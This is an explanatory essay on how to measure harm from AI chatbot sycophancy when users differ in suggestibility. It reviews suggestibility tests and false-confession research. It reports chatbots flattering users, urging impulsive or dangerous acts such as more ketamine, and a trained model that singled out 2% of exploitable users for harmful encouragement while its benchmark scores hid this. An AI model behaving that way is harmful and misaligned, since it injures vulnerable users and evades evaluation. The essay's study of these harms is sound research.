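# Measuring the harm of AI sycophancy when users differ in suggestibility

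## Why an average can mislead about sycophancy harm

Sycophancy is an AI chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm a user beyond what the facts or sound advice support. In the simplest case, the chatbot agrees with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe a looser kind, social sycophancy, in which the chatbot affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you". This answer contradicts the user's literal statement but still flatters them, and we can't look up whether the flattery was deserved as we could look up the capital of France.

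In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, meaning that it validates the user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Sycophancy also differs from hallucination, the production of claims that have no basis in reality or data. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that a sycophantic answer can be entirely accurate, because sycophancy is defined by the aim of pleasing the user.

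Developers partly create sycophancy through training. Late in training, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If user approval feeds into the score, and users approve of agreement, the model comes to agree more. It is unclear how strong this effect is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one (by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset and 1.5 in another), and in many of the cases where they preferred it, the user was right.

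The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by aggregate measures such as ratings and usage. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it on the strength of the favourable results. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and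 a favourable average over a small test group was very weak evidence of how the update would affect the worst-affected among them.

### Behaviour, harm and the arithmetic of the mean

Most tests of sycophancy measure how often a model gives agreeable answers to a fixed set of messages, usually with the help of a judge model (a second language model that scores the first one's responses). Harm is what happens to the person afterwards, such as losing a friend, becoming surer of a false belief, or stopping a medical treatment. To measure it, a researcher needs a treatment effect, the difference in a person's or group's outcome between a sycophantic model and a stated comparison model. The comparison has to be stated because the size of the effect depends on it. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed what users had done with one that disapproved. They did not include a neutral model,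 partly because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

How often a model is sycophantic can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. A model that confirmed half of its users' errors about geography would do little damage. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. A single answer like that could do serious harm but would barely change the model's overall rate of sycophancy.

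The average hides large differences even in how a model behaves. The software developer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Someone who talks to Claude mainly about a spiritual awakening would therefore encounter sycophancy much more often than the overall rate suggests.

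The problem is worse for harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people use a sycophantic chatbot for a year, and a researcher could compare each person's wellbeing, on a 100-point scale, with what it would have been under a better model. In one scenario, every user loses 1 point. In another, 980 users lose nothing and 20 lose 50 points each. In both scenarios, the total loss is 1,000 points and the mean loss is 1 point.

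An average loss of one point per user calls for different responses depending on how the loss is spread. If all 1,000 users lose a point, no user needs more protection than any other, and the developer should modestly correct the default model, provided the change does not harm users by more than the point they would regain. If 20 users lose 50 points each, the developer has a reason to look for those 20 and build safeguards around them. If it can't do that, it has to decide whether to change the product for the 980 who are doing fine. A small study could easily overlook the problem, because a random sample of 50 users would miss all 20 more than a third of the time.

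The mean can also be zero. This happens if the 980 users each gain a point, because they enjoy the encouragement, and the 20 each lose 49 points. Nothing in the public record shows that the GPT-4o update affected users this way, but OpenAI could not have ruled it out from the aggregate figures it relied on.

### Four words for how users differ

Everyday language doesn't distinguish between several reasons why one person might be harmed more than another. For example, four users might each tell a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister. Both siblings were to blame each time, but the chatbot tells all four users that the sister was at fault.

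Ana believes it, and a week later she remembers her sister shouting, though her sister did not shout. Ana is suggestible, meaning that she tends to accept what others tell her and change her beliefs, memories or answers accordingly. She would respond much the same way to a friend or a police officer. Psychologists who work on police interviews study a narrower version called interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to give in to leading questions and change answers under pressure.

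Ben types "yes, you're right", closes the laptop and rings his sister to apologise. This is compliance, which means outwardly going along with what another party says without privately believing it. Compliance overlaps with suggestibility, and nobody could tell Ben and Ana apart using the transcript alone.

Carla would get an unremarkable score on a suggestibility test, and a friend who took her side would not have convinced her. But she thinks computers are impartial, so the chatbot's verdict convinces her. Her susceptibility is high. Susceptibility here means how much a given amount of sycophancy changes a particular person's beliefs or behaviour, whatever trait causes it. A moderator is a characteristic that affects the size of a treatment effect. Carla's belief that computers are impartial and Ana's suggestibility are both possible moderators. It is an empirical question whether suggestibility,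 as psychologists measure it, is a strong moderator when the other party is a chatbot.

Dev moves no further than the average user, but he has just lost his job and lives in his sister's flat, so he may lose his home over a slightly colder tone at breakfast. This makes him vulnerable, even though he is not easily led. Vulnerability is the widest of the terms and covers any condition, lasting or temporary, that raises a person's risk of harm, whether through susceptibility, heavier use or worse consequences. Ana and Carla are also vulnerable, because of their susceptibility.

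### How harm gathers in a few people

Concentration of harm is the share of total harm that falls on a specified small fraction of users. In the second version of the invented example, 2% of users bear all the harm. Real harm could become concentrated in four ways.

**The model treats some users differently.** *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training on approval can cause this. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by a language model. In therapy-like conversations, they made only 2% of these users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win a good rating from them. After training, the model encouraged destructive behaviour in the 2% and gave appropriate advice to the rest. Its scores on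 standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not change. Because the researchers built the weakness into artificial users, the experiment does not measure how often this happens in real products. It does show that a model can become dangerous to 2% of users without any change in its average benchmark score.

Commercial models also vary their behaviour, though less dramatically. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 of them 3,298 messages written to signal more or less openness to disagreement. Inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the message signalled low openness and 14.0% when it signalled high openness. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern using memory profiles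 distilled from two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The profiles were associated with 45% more sycophantic advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% more from GPT 4.1 Mini, but no significant change in GPT 5.1.

The most suggestible people do not necessarily receive the most agreement. A user who signals that disagreement is unwelcome may be stubborn rather than suggestible, and agreement may have little effect on someone whose mind is already made up.

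**Some users receive a larger dose.** Dose is how much sycophantic content a user receives, measured by frequency, length and strength. A model that behaved identically towards everyone would still give a far larger dose to someone who talked to it for four hours a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which a small number of participants used ChatGPT far beyond the required time. Those participants were more likely to report lower emotional wellbeing than at the start. It is unclear whether heavy use caused this, since unhappy people may seek out more conversation. The report infers that effects on users are probably limited to a small population and may disappear in an average over the whole platform.

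**The same chatbot behaviour affects some users more than others.** This is susceptibility, and it is the hardest of the four to establish because the researcher has to hold the chatbot's behaviour fixed and show that people still respond differently. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI drive apart people who lean opposite ways on a decision, and whether the effect is worse among frequent AI users. If anything, frequent users moved closer together than infrequent ones did (p = 0.02), so heavy use is a poor stand-in for susceptibility, at least on ordinary decisions.

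**The same change in belief harms some users more than others.** Wrongly believing that a dose can be skipped is more dangerous for someone who takes insulin than for someone who takes vitamins. Models do not reliably become more careful as the stakes rise. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, adding a user profile increased agreement by nearly the same amount for high-stakes messages (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94).

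These four routes can compound. If they multiplied, a user at twice the average on each would suffer sixteen times the average harm, without being extreme on any one of them. They could also offset one another, as when a stubborn user receives plenty of agreement but hardly changes their beliefs.

Chance can also concentrate harm in some users. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated identical, perfectly rational users. Each user began undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. In every round the user stated an opinion, the chatbot offered a piece of evidence, and the user updated by the rules of probability, assuming the chatbot was impartial. In a sycophantic round the chatbot offered whichever claim, true or invented, best supported what the user had just said. With a chatbot that was sycophantic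 in 80% of rounds, some users became nearly certain of the truth within 100 rounds and others nearly certain of the falsehood, solely because different opinions and evidence had come up by chance.

The model covers a single yes-or-no belief and treats users as identical, which real people are not. Still, it shows that finding most of the harm in a few users is not enough to conclude that they were a susceptible type. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to measure a trait before the conversations begin and find that it predicts who ends up worse off.

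### Two positions

Researchers disagree about how widely the harm is spread among users. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". In their experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people surer that they were in the right, and the effect held after controlling for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found a slower effect in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Over three weeks of talking to sycophantic AI, members of a sample chosen to match the US census came to report less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

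The other view, that serious harm falls mainly on a susceptible minority, is based on severe cases. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 documented cases of people becoming confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and at least 14 deaths linked to the serious ones. These cases involve a tiny fraction of chatbot users, though undocumented cases must exist. Even a tiny fraction can be many people, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

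Neither the average shifts nor the severe cases establish whether sycophancy affects most users or only a suggestible minority. An average shift of one point on a seven-point scale could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that a third of participants moved by three and the rest didn't move. Controlling for personality rules out personality as the explanation, but not traits that nobody measured. The severe cases do not all involve people whom a clinician would have identified as vulnerable beforehand. Eugene Torres, an accountant, had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

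The two positions are also compatible, because they mostly concern different outcomes. Nearly all users could feel a little more justified after a quarrel while few lose touch with reality. A single mechanism could produce both effects. Suppose a chatbot raises every user's confidence that they can do without their medication by 5 points out of 100, and people stop taking it once their confidence reaches 60. Only those who started between 55 and 60 will stop, so all of the medical harm falls on them, even though everyone's confidence rose equally.

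## What suggestibility tests measure

To learn whether sycophancy does most of its harm to suggestible people, researchers need to measure suggestibility before participants talk to a chatbot. The best-known test is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised in 1983 to measure interrogative suggestibility. The test is a short staged interview, so it records how people respond when someone misleads them rather than how suggestible they think they are.

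### The test step by step

An interviewer reads a story aloud. In the first version of the scale, robbers take a woman's handbag while she is on holiday in Spain. In the second, a couple saves a boy from a bicycle accident. The participant then repeats everything they remember and earns one point per correct detail, up to 40. After about 50 minutes of unrelated tasks, they recall the story again, and the interviewer then asks 20 questions about it.

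Five of the questions are neutral and 15 are misleading. Ten of the misleading ones invite agreement with something false or absent from the story, such as "Did the woman's glasses break in the struggle?" when the story mentions no glasses. The other five each offer two wrong answers, such as "Did the couple have a dog or a cat?" when there was no pet. Yield 1 is the number of misleading questions the participant goes along with.

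The interviewer then firmly tells every participant, however well they did, that they have made a number of errors and must answer all the questions again, more accurately. Yield 2 is the number of misleading questions the participant accepts in the second round. Shift is the number of clear changes of answer, in either direction, across all 20 questions. Total suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift, with a maximum of 35.

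Suppose Ana, who came to believe the chatbot's version of her quarrel, takes the test. She accepts the suggestion in 6 of the 15 misleading questions and, after the criticism, changes 5 of her 20 answers. Her Yield 1 is 6, her Shift is 5 and her Total is 11. If she accepts three new suggestions, drops one she had accepted and changes one neutral answer, her Yield 2 is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8. Dropping the false suggestion adds a point to her Shift even though it brings her closer to the truth, because Shift measures how unstable answers are under criticism.

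Ben, who says "yes, you're right" to end a conversation, could also score 11. *Reducing interrogative suggestibility* (Szpitalak and Polczyk, 2020) describes an experiment that tried to separate people like Ana from people like Ben. After the test, participants said whether each detail had come from the story or from the questions. They had often accepted a suggestion while knowing it came from the questions, which is compliance. Compliant answers outnumbered sincere ones overall, especially in Shift.

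A newer measure, delayed suggestibility, comes closer to what happened to Ana. Participants recall the story again a week later, and the researcher counts the false details that came from the questions. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024) tested 454 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15. On average, the children accepted the suggestion in 7.5 misleading questions but recalled only 0.7 false details a week later. Ordinary forgetting explains part of the gap, since by then they recalled only about 11 of the 40 true details. But the correlation between Yield 1 and delayed suggestibility was just 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so accepting a suggestion in an interview is weak evidence that a person will later remember it as true.

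### Why people give way

Gudjonsson and Clark proposed in 1986 that people accept a suggestion only if they are uncertain of the right answer, trust the questioner's intentions, and think they ought to be able to answer. Someone asked whether the pet was a dog or a cat will resist the suggestion that there was a pet if they are sure there wasn't one, suspect a trick, or feel free to say they don't know.

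Even when all three conditions hold, people can resist a misleading question. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026) distinguishes three ways of resisting: a plain "no", a "don't know", and an explanation such as "that was not mentioned". Of the 15 misleading questions, Italian schoolchildren accepted an average of 7.5, answered "no" to 4.7, rejected 1.9 with an explanation and said "don't know" to 0.9. Explanations are the most secure of the three, because they show that the child has noticed where the false detail came from.

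If this model is right, a score describes a person in a particular situation. The same person should score lower with a questioner they distrust or on a story they know well.

### Norms, spread and reliability

*Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) collects average scores from several countries. The table shows some of them alongside those of the Italian schoolchildren. The standard deviations, in brackets, measure how widely scores spread around the average.

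| Sample | People | Yield 1 | Shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English general population, face to face | 157 | 4.6 (3.0) | 2.9 (2.5) | 7.5 (4.6) |
| German students, face to face | 101 | 5.5 (2.6) | 3.6 (2.3) | 9.1 (3.9) |
| German students, online | 560 | 1.4 (1.4) | 1.8 (2.1) | 3.3 (2.8) |
| English students, online | 41 | 1.7 (1.4) | 4.3 (2.4) | 6.0 (3.2) |
| Japanese general population, online | 442 | 3.2 (3.4) | 5.3 (4.1) | 8.5 (6.2) |
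| Italian schoolchildren, face to face | 454 | 7.5 (3.5) | 5.5 (3.2) | 13.1 (5.4) |

Scores vary widely from person to person. In the English sample the standard deviation is more than half the average, so scores of 3 and 12 are both unremarkable. Ana's 11 would put her above roughly three quarters of that sample. It would put her in about the top 4% of the German online students, but below average among the Italian children. A score therefore means little without norms for the same format and a similar population.

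Researchers usually check a test's internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people who score high on some questions also tend to score high on the others. Gudjonsson's original figures were a middling 0.77 for Yield 1 and 0.67 for Shift. Raters who score the same answers hardly ever disagree, so the noise comes from the questions and the participants. *Factor structure of suggestibility revisited* (Polczyk, 2016) reports an alpha of 0.78 for the Total score in a Polish sample. Combined with the spread of English scores, that gives one person's score a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. Ana's true level could be anywhere from 7, slightly below average, to 15. The scale can compare groups, but it is too imprecise to identify individual users for protection.

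Most chatbot research happens on a screen, so the online results matter for it. When Hein and colleagues moved the test online, the alpha for Yield 1 fell to 0.43, and the scores could barely rank people by suggestibility. Eleven of the 15 misleading questions each fooled fewer than one student in ten, while a single question fooled 48% and accounted for a third of all the yielding.

Hein and colleagues suspect that unlimited reading time helped the students to remember the story, but the students recalled 19.7 details, fewer than the 21.3 that the English sample recalled after one hearing (though people may write down less than they would say aloud). The list of answers on the screen, which Hein and colleagues also raise, is a likelier explanation. It included "I do not know" and, for the false choices, "neither of them", so participants could see that they were allowed to refuse the suggestion.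 In the Gudjonsson–Clark model, this weakens the expectation that they should know the answer.

Written criticism can still lead people to accept more misleading questions. In the Japanese online sample, the average number accepted rose from 3.2 before the criticism to 6.6 after it.

### Who scores high

Suggestibility scores vary with age in both children and older adults. *Interrogative suggestibility in children and its relationship with memory and vocabulary* reports that Yield and Total fell with age among 160 children aged 6 to 12, and that children scored higher than adults. Vagni, Giostra and Simione (2024), in *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children*, found the same decline between 7 and 16, but only among children with at least moderate skill at recounting their own experiences. Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020), in *Interrogative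 suggestibility in the elderly*, tested 172 Italians aged 55 and over. The oldest group scored highest on every suggestibility measure, and age predicted both Yield and Shift better than any other variable in the study.

People who remember the story poorly or have low intelligence scores also tend to be highly suggestible. A diagnosis can be a poor guide to suggestibility. According to the 2026 dyslexia paper by Gudjonsson and colleagues, intellectual disability has the strongest link with suggestibility of any developmental condition, and people with fetal alcohol disorders also score high. But adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not give in unusually often, although they frequently answer "don't know". People with high-functioning autism score about the same as others of similar intellect.

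People who distrust their own memory might rely more on other people's. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to…*, gave 229 Italian adults two questionnaires, one about remembering things that never happened and one about forgetting. Worry about false memories correlated with Yield 1 (0.34) and with delayed suggestibility (0.33), but hardly at all with Shift. Worry about forgetting was unrelated to Yield 1. The 0.34 correlation is useful, but it accounts for only about 11% of the differences between people in Yield 1.

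In *Memory distrust and suggestibility*, a registered report (the journal accepts the design before the results exist), Dudek and Polczyk found that memory distrust had little or no connection with yielding to suggestion. The lasting distrust they measured concerned forgetting, though, and on that point the two studies largely agree. Yielding seems to depend instead on whether people fear that their memory invents things.

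### Compliance, self-report and hypnosis

The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale measures the tendency to go along with others, as Ben does, using 20 true-or-false statements about eagerness to please and avoidance of conflict. Scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between sittings one to three months apart. In the original study of 119 adults, compliance correlated at 0.40 with Yield 1 and 0.53 with Shift, which fits the idea that Shift reflects social pressure. Later samples did not repeat this pattern. The correlations with Yield 1 and Shift were 0.50 and 0.17 in the 454 schoolchildren, and 0.25 and 0.17 in the 229 adults. Shift is therefore a poor substitute for the questionnaire as a measure of compliance. Among the 229 adults, compliance did not correlate with delayed suggestibility (−0.03), as one would expect if compliant people never believed the suggestion.

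The Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale covers suggestibility in everyday life. Its main part has 64 items on advertising, persuasion, conformity to friends, catching other people's sensations, and bodily reactions to things like scary films. Companion scales bring the total to 95 items. A 21-item version, the Short Suggestibility Scale, correlates at 0.93 with the full suggestibility score, according to *Does Really One in Ten Believe Capital Punishment Exists*, an Austrian survey study that used the short version. One item reads "I frequently change my opinion after talking with others". This seems close to what a chatbot study would need to measure, but the scale depends on people noticing when others influence them, so a person who absorbs suggestions without noticing could answer honestly and still score low.

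Hypnotic scales are the oldest of these tests. The Harvard Group Scale begins with a hypnotic induction and then suggests, for instance, that the participant's arm has gone rigid or that a fly is buzzing around them. The score is how many of the 12 suggestions produce a visible response. The Barber Suggestibility Scale gives eight similar suggestions without hypnosis. *Direct verbal suggestibility* (Oakley, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) treats hypnotic responsiveness as one part of a broader trait, the tendency to respond to open suggestions like these.

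### One trait or several?

The largest body of evidence indicates that suggestibility is not a single trait, so a chatbot study can't treat these tests as interchangeable and choose the quickest. *Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025) pooled 55 correlations between scales from 18 studies. Scales that use open suggestions, like the Harvard and Barber scales, correlated with one another at 0.62, and interrogative scales at 0.86. The correlation between the two families was 0.07, so responses to hypnosis account for about half of one percent of the variance in responses to leading questions.

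Stein and colleagues note that people with dissociative disorders respond strongly to open suggestion but score normally on interrogative tests, while people with psychosis show the reverse. A single suggestibility trait could not easily produce both patterns.

Polczyk also found two uncorrelated factors, one for open suggestions and one for hidden ones, when he gave five tests to 118 young adults. The hidden factor included the Gudjonsson scale, as well as a test in which people report seeing a light brighten when it has not and one in which they detect aggression in friendly dialogues. This is some evidence for a broad trait of susceptibility to hidden influence. Earlier studies mostly failed to find such a trait, though Polczyk blames their crude tests. In a 1964 study that he cites, three tests of hidden influence did not correlate with each other. One measured how far people changed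 their opinions after false reports of what their peers thought, and another measured how easily a persuasive message swayed them. These two tasks resemble a conversation with a chatbot more closely than a hypnotic induction does.

The best evidence for a general trait comes from self-report. *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* (Liuzza, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2024) reports a general factor across the scale's items in two samples, of 345 and 277 people, and concludes that separate subscale scores are not enough. But the items all come from one questionnaire, and people who tend to agree with statements, or who think of themselves as easily influenced, will score high on all of them. That alone could produce a general factor. Until self-reported suggestibility is shown to predict behaviour across different kinds of test, the evidence favours several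 traits.

People seem to vary in hypnotic suggestibility along a continuum rather than fall into two distinct groups, as Reshetnikov and Terhune (2022) found in *Taxometric evidence for a dimensional latent structure of hypnotic suggestibility*. If interrogative suggestibility is similar, any cut-off for "suggestible users" will be the researcher's choice, and the share of harm that falls on those users will depend on it.

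### Criticisms and replies

Critics argue that the Gudjonsson scale is partly a memory test. Someone who has forgotten the story has to guess, and a misleading question suggests an answer. The problem is most serious for people with intellectual disabilities, who give in much less when the questions concern events that mattered to them. Defenders can answer that uncertainty is part of what makes people suggestible, and that the scale includes a separate recall score, so researchers can adjust for memory. When Gudjonsson and colleagues did so in the memory-distrust study, compliance and fear of false memories still predicted Yield. The adjustment helps researchers compare groups, but they cannot use it to predict how someone with a poor memory for stories would respond to a suggestion about their own marriage.

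The interviewer's manner can also affect scores. Biondi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which young and older adults faced either a friendly or an abrupt interviewer. The two age groups had similar Shift scores with the friendly interviewer, but the older group shifted more than the younger group with the abrupt one. The Gudjonsson–Clark model predicts such effects, and a standard script reduces them. Still, the finding means interviewers can change which people look most suggestible, which is worse than raising or lowering everyone's score together.

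A third complaint is that Total suggestibility adds Yield 1 and Shift, which measure different things. The two scores correlated at only 0.35 in Hein and colleagues' sample, and even more weakly in Gudjonsson's original data. Someone who accepts 11 suggestions and never changes an answer gets the same Total as someone who accepts none and changes 11. Reporting the two scores separately is a simple solution.

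It is also unclear how far the scores carry over to other situations. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, a 2026 experiment, found that participants' Total suggestibility did not predict how many memory errors they made after reading a misleading report about an event. The scale's ability to predict how people respond to an agreeable chatbot therefore needs testing.

In court, defence experts have used the scale to argue that a confession was unreliable, and American judges have disagreed about whether to allow it. In 2001 the Massachusetts Appeals Court found no evidence in the case before it that the scale was valid or reliable. In 2003 the Oregon Court of Appeals held that testimony about a defendant's score was admissible. Defendants also have a motive to exaggerate, and in a 2013 experiment students who were told to fake raised their Yield scores, unless they had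 to do a second task at the same time. These objections mostly don't apply to chatbot studies, because participants gain nothing by faking, and errors that would be unacceptable in deciding one person's guilt can be acceptable in averages across hundreds of people.

### How far praise can move a score

Szpitalak and Polczyk tested whether boosting self-confidence makes people less suggestible. They gave the second version of the scale to 145 people aged 15 to 69, and treated four groups differently during the 50-minute break. The control group described their route to the laboratory and took some tests without feedback. The other three groups wrote about their greatest achievements and then received false praise. One group memorised a list of nouns and heard that their memory was good. Another took a computerised personality test and read that they were assertive, independent thinkers. The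 last group received both kinds of praise.

| Praise during the break | Yield | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Good memory | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Independent thinker | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Both | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Praise for memory reduced both scores, while praise for independence reduced only Shift. Szpitalak and Polczyk attribute this to a difference between the two tasks. Leading questions work when people doubt their memory, and believing they are independent doesn't remove that doubt. Criticism puts people under social pressure, which either kind of confidence helps them resist.

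The changes are large relative to the differences between people. The control group's average Total was 10.7, close to Ana's 11, while the group that received praise for their memory averaged 7.2, about the same as the English norm. A short exercise and false praise could therefore make a group of people like Ana score about average. The evidence has weaknesses, since each group had only 35 to 37 members and the groups did different tasks during the break. However, an earlier experiment by the same researchers also found this effect of praise for memory. Nobody has established how long the effect lasts.

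The experiment is consistent with suggestibility being a lasting trait, since praise could lower everyone's score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Szpitalak and Polczyk could not check this because they tested each person only once. The effect of praise is still a problem for chatbot research, because sycophantic chatbots praise their users. If participants took the test after the conversation, the chatbot might already have changed the trait the researchers meant to use as a moderator.

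### What a chatbot study could administer

The times below for questionnaires assume about ten seconds per item. The others follow reported timings or standard procedures.

| Measure | Task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Gudjonsson scale, standard | Story, recall, break, two rounds of questions | 60–65 |
| Gudjonsson scale, no break | The same without the 50-minute wait | 10–15 |
| Gudjonsson Compliance Scale | 20 true-or-false statements | 3–4 |
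| Short Suggestibility Scale | 21 ratings | 3–4 |
| Memory Distrust Scale | 20 ratings about false memories | 3–4 |
| Harvard Group Scale | Hypnotic induction and 12 suggestions | About 45 |

The hypnotic scale is the easiest to leave out, because it takes a long time to give and is almost unrelated to interrogative suggestibility. A shorter version would save time, but *HGSHS-5:G*, a study of a five-item version, reports that the short form keeps only items suggesting that the person can't make a movement, such as bending a locked arm, and so gives high scores to different people than the full scale does.

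Dropping the break from the Gudjonsson scale is easier to defend, since the manual allows interviewers to ask the questions straight after the first recall. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* used a version without the break and analysed only Yield, the part most relevant to suggestive questions. A chatbot study should keep the second round of questions, because some users will disagree with a chatbot at first and then give in when it insists.

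A reasonable set would be the Gudjonsson scale without the break, the Compliance Scale and the Short Suggestibility Scale, which together take about 20 minutes. Researchers should give these tests at least a few days before the first chatbot conversation, so that the interviewer's criticism doesn't affect the conversation and the chatbot's praise doesn't affect the scores. They should analyse the scores separately. If participants are already returning a week after the interview, asking them to recall the story again adds about five minutes and provides the delayed score. If only five minutes are available, researchers could use the Short Suggestibility Scale alone, though it measures how suggestible people think they are.

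The interview should take place by voice, in person or on a video call, with no list of answers shown. This avoids the format that flattened Yield in the German online study. It also makes cheating harder, since a participant who reads the story alone at home can copy it down or paste it into a chatbot to get the answers.

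## What false confessions show about who gives way

A suggestibility score is useful only if it predicts how people behave under pressure outside a test. False confessions are a demanding check, because an innocent person who gives way to the police may go to prison.

### Three kinds of false confession

Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, the latest scientific review of the field, distinguish voluntary, compliant and internalised false confessions.

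A voluntary false confession is one made without any pressure from the police. After Charles Lindbergh's infant son was kidnapped in 1932, 200 people claimed to have done it. The usual motive is to protect someone else. In one study, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed at some point, and about half of those gave this reason.

In a compliant false confession, suspects know they are innocent but confess to end the interrogation or to gain something, such as sleep or a phone call. In New York's Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations and immediately recanted. Juries convicted them anyway, and they were not exonerated for 13 years.

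In an internalised false confession, suspects come to believe that they committed the crime. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother dead in 1973. After hours of questioning, the police told him that a lie-detector test was infallible and that he had failed it. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said, and hours later, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He then described a vivid false memory of cutting her throat.

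Ben, who agreed with the chatbot so that the conversation would end, resembles a compliant confessor, and Ana, who came to remember her sister shouting, resembles Reilly. A signed statement can convict either kind of suspect, so the difference hardly affects the outcome in a police station. It matters a great deal for chatbot users, because nobody holds Ben to what he typed. A chatbot study should therefore measure what people believe and do after the conversation, and give little weight to whether they agreed during it.

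Like voluntary confessors, some users would have blamed the sister without any help from the chatbot. A study that counted everyone who ended up blaming her would attribute these users' view to the chatbot. Researchers need a comparison model to find out how many such users there are.

### A crashed computer and a broken lamp

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, devised an experiment that distinguishes signing a confession from believing it. The experimenter warned a student that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The student then typed letters while another person, secretly working with the researchers, read them aloud at 43 or 67 letters a minute. After about a minute, the computer crashed by design, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and all at first denied pressing it. In half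 of the sessions, the reader then claimed to have seen the student press the key, and in the other half she said she had not seen what happened.

Overall, 69% of students signed a confession. The rate was 35% at the slow pace with no witness and 100% at the fast pace with a false witness. Averaged over the two paces, the false witness raised the rate from 48% to 94%.

Someone else working with the researchers later asked the students what had happened. Nash and Wade report in *Innocent but Proven Guilty* that 65% of the group where everyone signed said they had pressed the key. A researcher who counted only signatures would have overstated the number of changed beliefs in that group by about half. In a chatbot study, someone unconnected with the chatbot can likewise ask participants about the quarrel a few days later.

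Pressing a wrong key by accident is easy to do and hard to rule out afterwards. Cole, Teboul and colleagues (2013), in *False Confessions and the Use of Incriminating Evidence*, argue that this uncertainty produced the confessions. They left 55 students, one at a time, in a room with a lamp that was already broken, and then accused each of breaking it. None confessed, even though an administrative assistant claimed, for about half of them, to have heard the lamp break while they were inside.

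Three of the five authors were senior partners in a company that trains interrogators, and the questioning was little more than "Are you sure?". The false-evidence group had only 26 people, so it could have produced no confessions by chance even if the underlying confession rate were as high as about 11%. Still, the contrast with 94% is too large to dismiss, and it fits the Gudjonsson–Clark model, in which people accept a suggestion only if they are uncertain. A quarrel between siblings is more like the key than the lamp, because Ana was there but can't easily check who was more to blame.

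### Age as a moderator

Redlich and Goodman (2003), in *Taking responsibility for an act not committed*, repeated the computer crash experiment with 96 people in three groups, aged 12 to 13, 15 to 16, and 18 to 26. This time, participants who signed to take the blame faced ten hours of retyping. Half of each group saw false evidence against them. Younger participants were more likely to take responsibility, and 78% of the youngest group signed.

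Owen-Kostelnik and colleagues (2006), in *Testimony and Interrogation*, also note that the false evidence raised the chance of confessing more in both teenage groups than among the adults, so age moderated its effect.

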